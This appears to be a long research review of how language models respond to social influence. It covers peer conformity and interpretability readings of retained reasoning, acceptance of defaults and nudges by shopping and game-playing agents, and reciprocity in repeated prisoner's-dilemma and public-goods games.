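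To find such traces, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a method from the 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes the internal state at a given layer and ranks the words that this state would make the model more likely to say, then or later, on average across many texts. Ni and Zou measured how often the middle step appeared among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place of the same kind. A score of 0 means the middle step appeared no more often than the unrelated place. They chose the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

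A second version of the prompt replaced the model's first answer with "(answer submitted)". The scores below cover only the cases where the model yielded.

| Model | Yielded, first answer visible | Score | Yielded, first answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

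With the first answer visible, three of the four models clearly retained the middle step after yielding. The logit lens, an older method that reads each layer as if it were the last, gave scores of at most 0.06 in the same cases. Yielding weakened the trace of that step. The score fell by about a tenth in Qwen3.5 4B, about half in Qwen3.6 27B and more in the others, compared with the same questions when the peers had agreed with the model.

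The second version hides the models' earlier answer to test whether they were only working backwards from it. All four still retained the middle step, so they could derive that step from the question alone. Hiding the answer also made three models yield more, and in Qwen3.5 4B the rate rose from 8% to 89%. Deutsch and Gerard found something similar in people. Among students behind partitions, errors fell from 5.9 to 1.4 if they wrote down their own judgment first, and to 3.9 if they wrote it on a pad that they then wiped clean. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to commitment. In a model, the visible answer may just be another assertion in the prompt, one that favours the right option.

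Ni and Zou then tested whether the retained step could still affect the answer by adding its direction to the internal state of models that had yielded. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one again in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5 4B, compared with 8% when they added the direction of an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6 27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the step's direction did not work in Gemma or Llama, but adding the direction of the original answer worked in all four models.

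### What internal readings can show

A model does not necessarily believe the information that a researcher can decode from it. It has to process a question about the Sagrada Familia whatever it goes on to answer, so "Spain" might appear just because the question is about a Spanish landmark. Ni and Zou make no claim about belief. They also found traces of the intermediate step behind the peers' answer in models that had yielded, so the internal state did not simply preserve the original view.

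The information may also play no part in producing the answer. Only an intervention can test this, and Ni and Zou's gave reasonably clear evidence in one model. The jury experiment found that the peers' words took effect in the middle layers, but this does not show whether they persuaded the model.

A low score is even harder to interpret. In a control test, a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular wrong answer regardless of what they believed. They obeyed, and the score for the middle step fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen3.5 4B and to almost zero in the other three. An order gives a model no reason to change its mind, so Llama's score of 0.03 does not show that the peers persuaded it.

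Other methods train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained such probes on LLaMA 30B. The probes classified scientific facts correctly about 82% of the time, but negated versions of such facts only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. After further training on other negated sentences, they still reached at most 60%. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth in the training examples rather than truth itself.

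*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. A probe that worked before a debate may therefore give misleading results after it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors and concluded that current ones cannot support confident claims about what models believe.

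Asking the model directly doesn't avoid the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a prompt asking what a model really thinks is still part of the context. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) adds that a follow-up question may show only what a model favours when asked, not what it believed earlier. This problem matters less for Huang and colleagues' main result, which concerns the answers agents gave after the discussion.

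### Which influence the evidence favours

On factual questions, the evidence favours informational influence, because models' private answers change, often without any public agreement. Normative influence appears mainly when the prompt describes an audience or negative consequences for disagreeing, and is clearest on questions of opinion.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* supports this for six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model chose between two words to complete a sentence, after reading that ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often alone. The models then chose that word more often, by 49 percentage points on average, if they also used it fairly often when completing the sentence freely. The rise was 30 points for a word they had never used but that was close in meaning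 to their most frequent choice, and zero for a word that gave the sentence a largely different meaning. A tendency to fit in with the group should have moved the models at least somewhat towards the last kind of word, as many of Asch's students moved towards a plainly wrong line. But when several words fit, a model gives up little by agreeing, and any added text might sway a choice between close alternatives.

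This partly supports the useful-rule account, since a rule for learning from others has to change private answers. However, the wording account predicts the same change, because the private prompt in Huang and colleagues' experiment still contained the adversaries' claims. A useful rule should also have made these models better at keeping to facts they knew when one speaker persisted. Imitation is the better explanation when a model responds to a named ballot or a performance review that cannot affect it, although the model may also just be playing the role in the prompt.

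An experiment that varied the peers' reliability while recording private answers could separate a useful rule from a response to wording.

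## Whether models treat a default as information

A majority's answer is informative if its members know something about the question. In the same way, a default is informative if whoever set it knew what would suit the chooser. The psychologist Craig McKenzie and colleagues put this idea in the title of a 2006 paper, *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*. A company that automatically enrols new employees in a pension plan presumably thinks that the plan suits most of them. Keeping a default also saves the cost of finding and comparing alternatives. An agent should keep it, without checking, whenever

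expected value of the default ≥ expected value of what it would find by searching − cost of searching.

An agent that uses defaults sensibly should keep them more often when someone competent with the same goals chose them, when checking the alternatives takes a lot of effort, or when the agent is bad at searching. It should keep them less often when it can already see that the default is bad. If the agent responds only to the wording, these conditions should make little difference.

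### Baskets with hidden prizes

Many experiments on defaults also test other nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people in 2023. The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 prizes of each kind. A table shows how many points each kind of prize is worth, and these values always total 30. The number of prizes of each kind in each basket is hidden, and the player loses 2 points for each number revealed. A basket picked at random is worth 150 points on average. In half of the games, the player could accept a default basket at the start or decline it and play on.

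The default was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what the prizes were worth. If all prizes are worth the same, this is the best basket. But if prize A is worth 25 points and prize B is worth 5, a default with 4 A and 9 B is worth 145 points, while a basket with 7 A and 4 B is worth 195 despite having fewer prizes. Players see the prize values before they decide, so a careful player who knew how the default was chosen would accept it when the values are similar and pay to check it when they are very unequal.

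In games without a default, people chose the basket that would have been the default 51% of the time. When it was offered as the default, people chose it 88% of the time, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 100% of the time. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of games in which the prompt suggested a randomly chosen basket.

| | Chose the default when offered | Points without a default | Points with a default | Took a random early suggestion |
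|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 | 99% |

Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive because they followed the default more than people did. But the models that always took the default earned 179.5 points, at least as much as people and not far below the theoretical optimum of about 184. None of them did nearly as well by searching. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini earned only 143 points, less than it would have earned by picking baskets at random, because it spent so many points revealing numbers.

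The earnings also show how reliable defaults would have to be for accepting all of them to beat searching. If a share *q* of defaults are as good as these and the rest are random baskets, accepting every default earns 150 + 29.5*q* points on average. This is more than GPT-4o earns by searching when *q* is above 43%, and more than people earn by searching when *q* is above 37%. GPT-4o Mini would earn more by accepting every default than by searching, even if every default were random. High acceptance was therefore mostly reasonable in this game. The models went too far in accepting so uniformly, since a model that accepts every default cannot be adjusting to how unequal the prize values are.

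Cherep and colleagues also found that people accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket. This is a weak test of judgment, because players had to accept or decline before revealing anything, when they knew only the prize values. Gemini 1.5 Pro behaved more like an agent that checks advice. It never accepted the default at the start unless it had seen examples of people's games, yet it ended up with the default basket about 90% of the time overall.

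The random suggestions are better evidence of excessive acceptance. Each came with a line such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!", which revealed the basket's largest number for free. The suggested basket was otherwise no better than the rest on average. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, as much as people did, but it earned no more than 159 when a suggestion came at the start. Claude 3 Haiku accepted a useful default and a random suggestion almost equally often.

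### More reasoning and cheaper search

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports an enlarged study of 14 models. The stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not differ significantly from people in how often they chose defaults or suggested baskets. The amount of reasoning also mattered within a single model. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time at its minimal reasoning setting, but at its medium setting it took the default less often than people did.

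Prompting helped less. Neither telling models to reason step by step nor showing them 12 games played by people removed the excess, though the example games brought some models, including GPT-4o, closer to people in how much they revealed before choosing.

In the default games, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and more than 100 times as much at medium effort. The extra reasoning adds little when the default is as good as it was here, because blind acceptance already earns close to the maximum. It is more useful when a cue might be useless, as the suggestions were. A default did not reduce effort for every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much in games with a default as in games without one, possibly because it was evaluating the offer.

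None of these studies varied the cost of search while offering a default, so the prediction that higher search costs increase acceptance of the default remains untested. The closest evidence comes from games in which revealing numbers for one kind of prize cost 1 point instead of 3. Starting with the discounted prize's row makes sense if that prize is the most valuable. People started there 94% of the time when it was and 57% when it was not. GPT-5 Mini started there 95% of the time even when another prize was worth more, so it responded to the discount but gave too little weight to the prize's value.

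### Two collective games and four sentences

In the basket game, a default could stand in for hidden information. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested defaults in two games whose rules and payoffs were in the prompt. One is the shared-resource game, where players choose how many tokens to take. In the other, four players each have 50 units of money and contribute between 0 and 30 to a public account. If the contributions reach 60, which is 15 each when split equally, everyone keeps what is left in their private account. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of it.

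The seven models that played were GPT-5.1, three versions of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. Each made a single choice, and the GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so the results describe the models' first responses.

The researchers measured default pull, the probability that a value gains by becoming the default. For example, Gemma gave 26 a probability of 0.62 when 26 was the default and at most 0.03 when there was no default, so the pull was about 0.6. A pull of 0 means that making a value the default did not change its probability, and a negative pull means that the model became less likely to choose it.

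Every prompt with a default stated the number, as in "Your extraction this round: 26," followed by one of four sentences. The table shows the average pull over all models and default values in each game, and the probability that three of the models gave to 26.

| Second sentence | Pull, resource game | Pull, public account | GPT-5.1, P(26) | Qwen3.5 9B, P(26) | Llama 3.3, P(26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
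| Pre-selected; "you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Pre-filled; "you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Shown by default; "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

If models read defaults as advice, the last sentence should have the strongest effect, because it is the only one that names a source and calls the number a suggestion. In the resource game, it had no more effect than the second sentence, which recommends nothing. In the public-account game, it had less effect than either of the first two. Repetition alone does not explain the pattern either, because the last three sentences all repeat the number, yet the third had the weakest effect in both games. Its invitation to choose freely weakened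 the effect of a default of 11, which is close to the best choice for the group, as well as that of a default of 26.

In Montero-Porras and colleagues' data, average pull varied more across models than across sentences, which does not support their conclusion that wording matters more than which model is answering. In the resource game, average pull ranged from 0.42 to 0.70 across the four sentences and from 0.32 to 0.77 across the seven models. In the public-account game, the ranges were 0.15 to 0.43 for sentences and 0 to 0.63 for models. The effect of wording also differed between models. GPT-5.1 kept 26 and Llama rejected it whatever the sentence, while Qwen's response depended almost entirely on the sentence.

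### What a default of 26 could tell a player

Montero-Porras and colleagues included 26 because no benchmark recommends it, and they call it indefensible. That is slightly too strong. If the other three players take *S* tokens in total, a player who takes *x* earns

*x*(2.3 − 0.025(*S* + *x*)),

which is highest when *x* = (92 − *S*)/2. People take 14.4 tokens on average without a default, so a selfish player who expects three such people should take about 24. Choosing 26 would cost that player very little. But the models that kept 26 could have chosen it without a default, and Gemma almost never did.

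A default might also help a player predict what the others will do, if they see the same number. If the other three players each keep 26, they take 78 tokens and the best reply is 7. If they each keep 18, the best reply is 19. A player who used the default as a forecast would therefore keep 18 and reject 26. Llama did this under the first sentence, giving 18 a probability of 0.99 and 26 a probability of 0.01.

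The public-account game also tests this interpretation. If the others keep a default of 15, they contribute 45, and contributing 15 reaches the target. If they keep 0, the target is out of reach and contributing is a waste. If they keep 30, they contribute 90, and contributing nothing is best. The forecast therefore supports keeping 0 and 15 but not 30. Llama showed good judgment in the resource game, but here it kept the default of 30 about as readily as the other two. Under the first sentence, its pull was 1.00 for the default of 15 and averaged 0.96 for 0 and 30.

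Under the first sentence, GPT-5.4's average pull was 0.63 in the resource game and 0.04 in the public-account game. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with averages of 0.35 and 0.97. A general rule of keeping defaults would not produce this reversal.

### Defaults that match the model's own choice

Montero-Porras and colleagues also asked whether a default has a stronger pull when it conflicts with what the model would have chosen without it. In the resource game, the average pull was 0.58 for defaults that conflicted with the model's first choice and 0.25 for those that agreed with it. In the public-account game, the averages were 0.50 and 0.25.

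Part of this difference arises because a default can pull a model by at most 0.1 towards a value that already had a probability of 0.9, but by up to 1 towards a value the model never chose. The labels are also unreliable, because a model's "first choice" was only the most probable of the tested defaults and could be unlikely among all 31 numbers. In the resource game, GPT-5.4 had a pull of 0.95 towards its supposed first choice, so that number's probability was at most 0.05 beforehand. These results therefore do not show that models follow a default more readily when they disagree with it.

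The same limit affects the test with fewer options. When models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, defaults had less pull in both games. Fewer options may make it easier to judge each one, which would reduce the need for advice. But with three options, the average probability of choosing each one before any default is one third, so the average pull over all three cannot exceed two thirds, compared with a limit of 0.97 for 31 options.

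Models followed defaults more than people did in the basket game, but not consistently in this one. A default of 23 moved people's average choice 63% of the way from their usual choice to the default, and the models' average 59% of the way. A default of 11 moved people's average 44% of the way, and the models' average slightly past the default.

### Pre-selected groceries and customer ratings

Most models in the two collective games were not allowed to reason, and neither those games nor the basket game had a visual interface. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents that operate a web browser. The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent shopped for a meal in a simulated grocery store and chose between two products in each of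 six categories.

In one version of the store, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, a label stated that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product the nudge favoured, so if it had no effect, models would choose the favoured product 50% of the time.

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
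| Pre-selected product | 92% | 86% |
| Product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work on agents rather than making agents more robust. They base this on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking. A simpler explanation is that customer satisfaction is better evidence of quality than a default, which a shop may set for reasons that have nothing to do with the buyer. An agent that weighs evidence should rely more on the rating and less on the default as it reasons more, and both changes were in that direction.

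The high rates don't clearly show that agents follow defaults too much, either. The user asked only for the agent's "preferred product" and gave no criteria. If two cartons of milk seem equally good, even weak evidence from a default should settle the choice every time. A better test would pre-select one product and give the other a visible advantage that the user had asked for.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash went from keeping 84% of pre-selected products to keeping 48%, about the share it would choose if it ignored the default. The default raised the odds of choosing a product about 16-fold in the smaller models and 5-fold in the larger ones, while the satisfaction label had more influence on the larger models. This also fits the idea that stronger models distinguish better between the two cues, but the researchers had not planned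 the comparison by size, and each group contained only three models.

### Shopping agents and the first acceptable offer

A shop can also steer agents by deciding what they see first. The best test of this is *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a set of nine simulated online stores. Each task states what the user wants, and exactly one product is best on every criterion, so the researchers know when an agent has chosen badly, unlike with the grocery store. Each store has two versions with the same products and prices. One is neutral, and the other uses eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, pre-selected extras and costs that appear late. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral versions and 17.3% of the time in the versions with sales techniques.

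Defaults contributed little to this drop. The researchers also tested each technique alone on GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort. In the neutral version of the general store, the model always bought the best product. Sponsored listings reduced its success rate to 63.3%, and a biased ranking reduced it to 75.0%. Five other techniques, including pre-selected extras and bundles, each reduced it by between 1.7 and 10 percentage points.

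To test the effect of position, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the list. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The researchers conclude that prominence changes how agents treat a product they have seen. Purchases may also have risen because agents stopped searching before they reached a better product.

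Early stopping was clear in a harder version with 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral store and never in 50 attempts in the biased one. All 50 of those attempts ended on the first page with a product that met the basic requirements. Li and colleagues observe that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable when the first results are an unbiased sample, but a liability when the shop chooses the order.

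The model was able to search more thoroughly. When the researchers had it establish the user's goals before browsing and verify its decision before buying, its success in the biased store rose to 80%. In the smaller general store, which used all eight techniques, more reasoning alone raised the same model's success from 51.7% to 90.0%.

Whether agents favour the first option depends on the model and on how the options are presented. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) showed 28 models two or three hotels at a time and repeated each choice with the order changed. Only five models, all small or weak, picked the first hotel almost regardless of its price and quality. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), frontier models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, whatever their order in the search results. But when businesses sent offers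 one after another, models accepted the first offer 60 to 100% of the time.

These cases differ in whether seeing another option takes a further step. When every hotel is in view, most models compare them. When they have to open another page or wait for another offer, they often take the first acceptable one, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Satisficing is a mistake only if later options are likely to be better by enough to justify the wait. If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the model accepts the first. In the large biased store, a better product existed and the user had asked for the best, so stopping on the first page was clearly an error.

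### Rule, advice or wording

These models do not follow defaults consistently. Llama and GPT-5.4 each keep defaults in one game and mostly reject them in another, and changing a sentence can take Qwen from rejecting a number to choosing it almost every time. For models that answer without reasoning, the best general explanation is that they respond to the wording. This has to include what the words mean, because an invitation to choose freely weakens a default even when the sentence repeats the number.

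The evidence suggests that stronger models that reason first come closer to weighing a cue by its value. They accept good defaults about as often as people do, and accept random suggestions no more often. In the grocery store, more reasoning made them rely less on a pre-selected box and more on a customer rating. But they still stop searching too early when a shop controls the order of its products.

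These experiments don't show whether models read a default as implied advice, because none of them varied who set it. A direct test would keep the default number and its wording the same but attribute the default to an expert acting for the user, a seller who profits from it or a random draw. A model that reads defaults as advice should give the most weight to the expert's default, less to the seller's and none to the random one.

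## How models reward and punish in repeated games

Just as an agent can infer something about whoever set a default, it can use a partner's past moves in a repeated game to predict what the partner is likely to do next. The agent's own moves also influence what the partner does. A player who reciprocates sensibly therefore adjusts to the partner and to the value of the remaining rounds.

### Cooperation after each outcome

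Researchers measure reciprocity by counting how often a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. In the table, the player's own move comes first, so CD means the player cooperated and the partner defected.

| Rule | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Never forgives | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
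| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats its own last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A grim trigger player cooperates until its partner first defects, then defects in every later round. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, so it returns to cooperation after both players defect.

The last two columns use a method from *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026). Reciprocity is the average of the CC and DC values minus the average of the CD and DD values, which isolates the effect of the partner's last move. Persistence is the average of the CC and CD values minus the average of the DC and DD values, which isolates the effect of the player's own last move.

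A measure of reciprocity should separate the effect of the partner's last move from the effect of the player's own last move, because the partner may be copying the player. A model that picked a move at the start of each game and always repeated it would, against tit-for-tat, cooperate after nearly every cooperation by the partner and defect after every defection. It would seem to reciprocate while ignoring the partner completely. The reciprocity score can also miss a real response. Win-stay-lose-shift responds to the partner's defection by defecting if it last cooperated and cooperating if it last defected, so the two effects cancel and it scores 0.

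### A single defection

In the experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating with a partner that defected only in the first of ten rounds. It behaved much the same way when the researchers relabelled or reordered the options or changed the cover story.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive looks like a grudge, but it also earned the most points. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 10 points and mutual cooperation earns 8, so GPT-4 made 90 points in the last nine rounds instead of the 72 it would have made by forgiving. When the prompt described the partner's whole plan in advance, GPT-4 defected from the start, which again earned the most. When the prompt warned that the partner could make mistakes, GPT-4 returned to cooperating, which lowered its own score but raised the two players' combined score.

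Other tests make it less likely that GPT-4 was calculating. It played no differently in the final round or when the chance of another round changed. People, by contrast, often cooperate more when future rounds are likely.

Akata and colleagues also used a game in which two players score only if they choose the same option, but one prefers the first option (10 points against 7) and the other prefers the second. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option against a partner who alternated, so they matched only half the time. Yet when asked to predict the partner's moves, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round. It began to alternate only when the prompt told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

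The same instruction helped when GPT-4 played with people. Among 195 participants, those whose GPT-4 partner predicted their move before choosing its own coordinated more often and scored higher in the turn-taking game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but scores did not detectably change. Evidently, GPT-4 could work out what a partner was doing without using that information to choose a move.

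### Partners who move at random

An early study of longer games reached a more favorable conclusion about models. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner who always cooperated, but otherwise cooperated less than 30% of the time. Llama 2 switched from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when the partner cooperated more than about two thirds of the time, while GPT-3.5 changed more gradually.

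Fontana and colleagues then estimated which known strategies best matched each model's moves. Llama 3 resembled grim trigger, which cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game, against every kind of partner. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger when partners mostly defected, and an unconditional cooperator when partners cooperated more than 60% of the time. In earlier experiments, people usually defected throughout when conditions discouraged cooperation, and otherwise used a mixture of tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The researchers conclude that models are at least as cooperative as people.

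The comparison is loose, because the people in those experiments played against other people, who could reward or punish them. A random partner does neither, so a player earns most by always defecting, and by that standard the models' cooperation was a mistake. Later work also does not generally support the idea that models are nicer than people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that none of five small open models matched the human cooperation rate, whether partners stayed the same or changed between rounds.

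### Partners who respond

Tests of reciprocity are more informative when the partner reacts. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) paired five open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters with generous and extortionate partners for 30 rounds. A generous partner keeps mutual cooperation going, while an extortionate one cooperates just often enough to profit from the other player's cooperation.

Two ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, hardly distinguished between generous and extortionate partners. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Among the three reasoning models, Qwen3 8B cooperated 53 points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, a DeepSeek model 33 points more, and Olmo 3 7B only 2 points more.

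Qwen's written reasoning shows one reason it still defected too often. It calculated that if its partner cooperated with probability *p*, cooperating would earn 3*p* and defecting would earn 4*p* + 1. The second is always larger, so it defected. The arithmetic is right for a single round but leaves out the partner's reaction in later rounds. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 points, but Llama did not improve. The reminder did not identify the type of partner, so Qwen must have used the partner's moves to decide when to cooperate.

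Distinguishing partners in this way does not always improve a model's score. In theory, a player facing an extortionate strategy of this kind scores highest by cooperating, which yields slightly more than mutual defection. The reasoning models that retaliated scored close to the 1 point per round that mutual defection gives.

A model can also respond to its partner's moves but misidentify the partner's strategy. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model over 250 games. Against tit-for-tat, the model cooperated when it recognised the strategy, but it misidentified the partner in almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of those rounds, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. After a run of mutual defection, it usually mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects. The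 error is understandable because the two strategies look the same when the model itself keeps defecting and sees only the last ten rounds. It could have told them apart by cooperating once, which would have lost it 1 point.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used the broadest set of opponents, entering language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. They report that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies and, like them, started by cooperating, retaliated when provoked and were generous. The models usually settled into cooperation with cooperative partners and moved towards defection against hostile ones.

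However, part of the evidence is a count of matches won, which is a poor measure of reciprocity. A player outscores its partner only by defecting against cooperation more often than the partner does, so tit-for-tat never wins a match. The prompt also named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so a model could do well by recalling successful strategies that are widely described online.

Singh and colleagues also changed the partner's strategy mid-game. When a cooperative partner began to defect, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly recovered, although a player facing constant defection should stop cooperating altogether. The study's comparison with people is inconclusive because it had only ten participants and Singh and colleagues contradict themselves, reporting in one place that the models adapted faster than people and in another that the models adapted more slowly.

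### When more past rounds are visible

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that showing models a longer record of past rounds often destroys cooperation, even though it should help a player recognise its partner. They had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time, and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used a public-goods game (players pay into a pot that benefits everyone), the traveller's dilemma (the player who makes the lower claim gets a bonus) and a trust game (cooperating exposes a player to exploitation).

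| Cooperation, by number of past rounds shown | 0 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 12B, prisoner's dilemma | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues classed 18 of 28 model-game combinations as "cursed". Some of the changes they counted were small, such as a fall from 37.8% to 34.8% for Mistral 7B in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral were affected, and the other five models cooperated almost perfectly at every length above zero.

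They attribute the decline in cooperation to what the record contains. When they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented mutual cooperation, keeping the prompt the same length, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. They argue that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, both moves stay in the prompt for many rounds, and the accumulated defections lead to more. An agent that sees only two rounds soon loses sight of a past defection, which has much the same effect as forgiving it.

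A shift in the models' written reasoning may also be part of the explanation. With longer records, words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common. Models that kept cooperating also wrote more about the future. To test whether this mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public-goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game then rose from 34.8% to 100%. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned just to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Nobody checked whether it would still punish a partner who kept defecting.

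Reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game with the largest difference, with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first.

All this could be reciprocity that gives old defections too much weight, or a tendency to continue whatever pattern fills the prompt. The invented rounds do not separate the two explanations because they changed both the model's past moves and the partner's. Fontana and colleagues found that long records do not always encourage retaliation. Against a partner who always defected, Llama 2 started defecting within ten rounds. When it could see the whole game, it drifted back to full cooperation after about 50 rounds, but when it could see only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

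### A shared risk

Experiments with pairs of players don't show whether a model adjusts to the stakes as well as to other players. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a game designed to resemble climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps their remaining units; otherwise, everyone loses them with probability *p*.

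If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 and is certain to keep 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*). Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when *p* is above one half. When *p* is zero, players get nothing in return for what they contribute.

The table shows average contributions in groups of copies of one model. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's goal. The last three columns show results with neutral wording and a statement that only the model's own final payoff matters.

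| | *p* = 0.1 and 0.9, original | *p* = 0, original | *p* = 0, own payoff | *p* = 0.1, own payoff | *p* = 0.9, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

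Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed as if the risk were serious even when there was none. Neutral wording alone barely changed this, but stating the player's goal changed it for most of them, so part of the failure was uncertainty about that goal. Even with a clear goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. A very cautious player might pay 20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, so contributing at zero risk is the clearer mistake.

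People playing by the same rules did respond to the risk, though not especially well. Groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly identified whether contributing or keeping the money paid more, and their answers changed with the risk. Their contributions hardly changed, so ignorance of the payoffs does not fully explain their behaviour. GPT-4 had similarly predicted its partner's turn-taking but did not join in.

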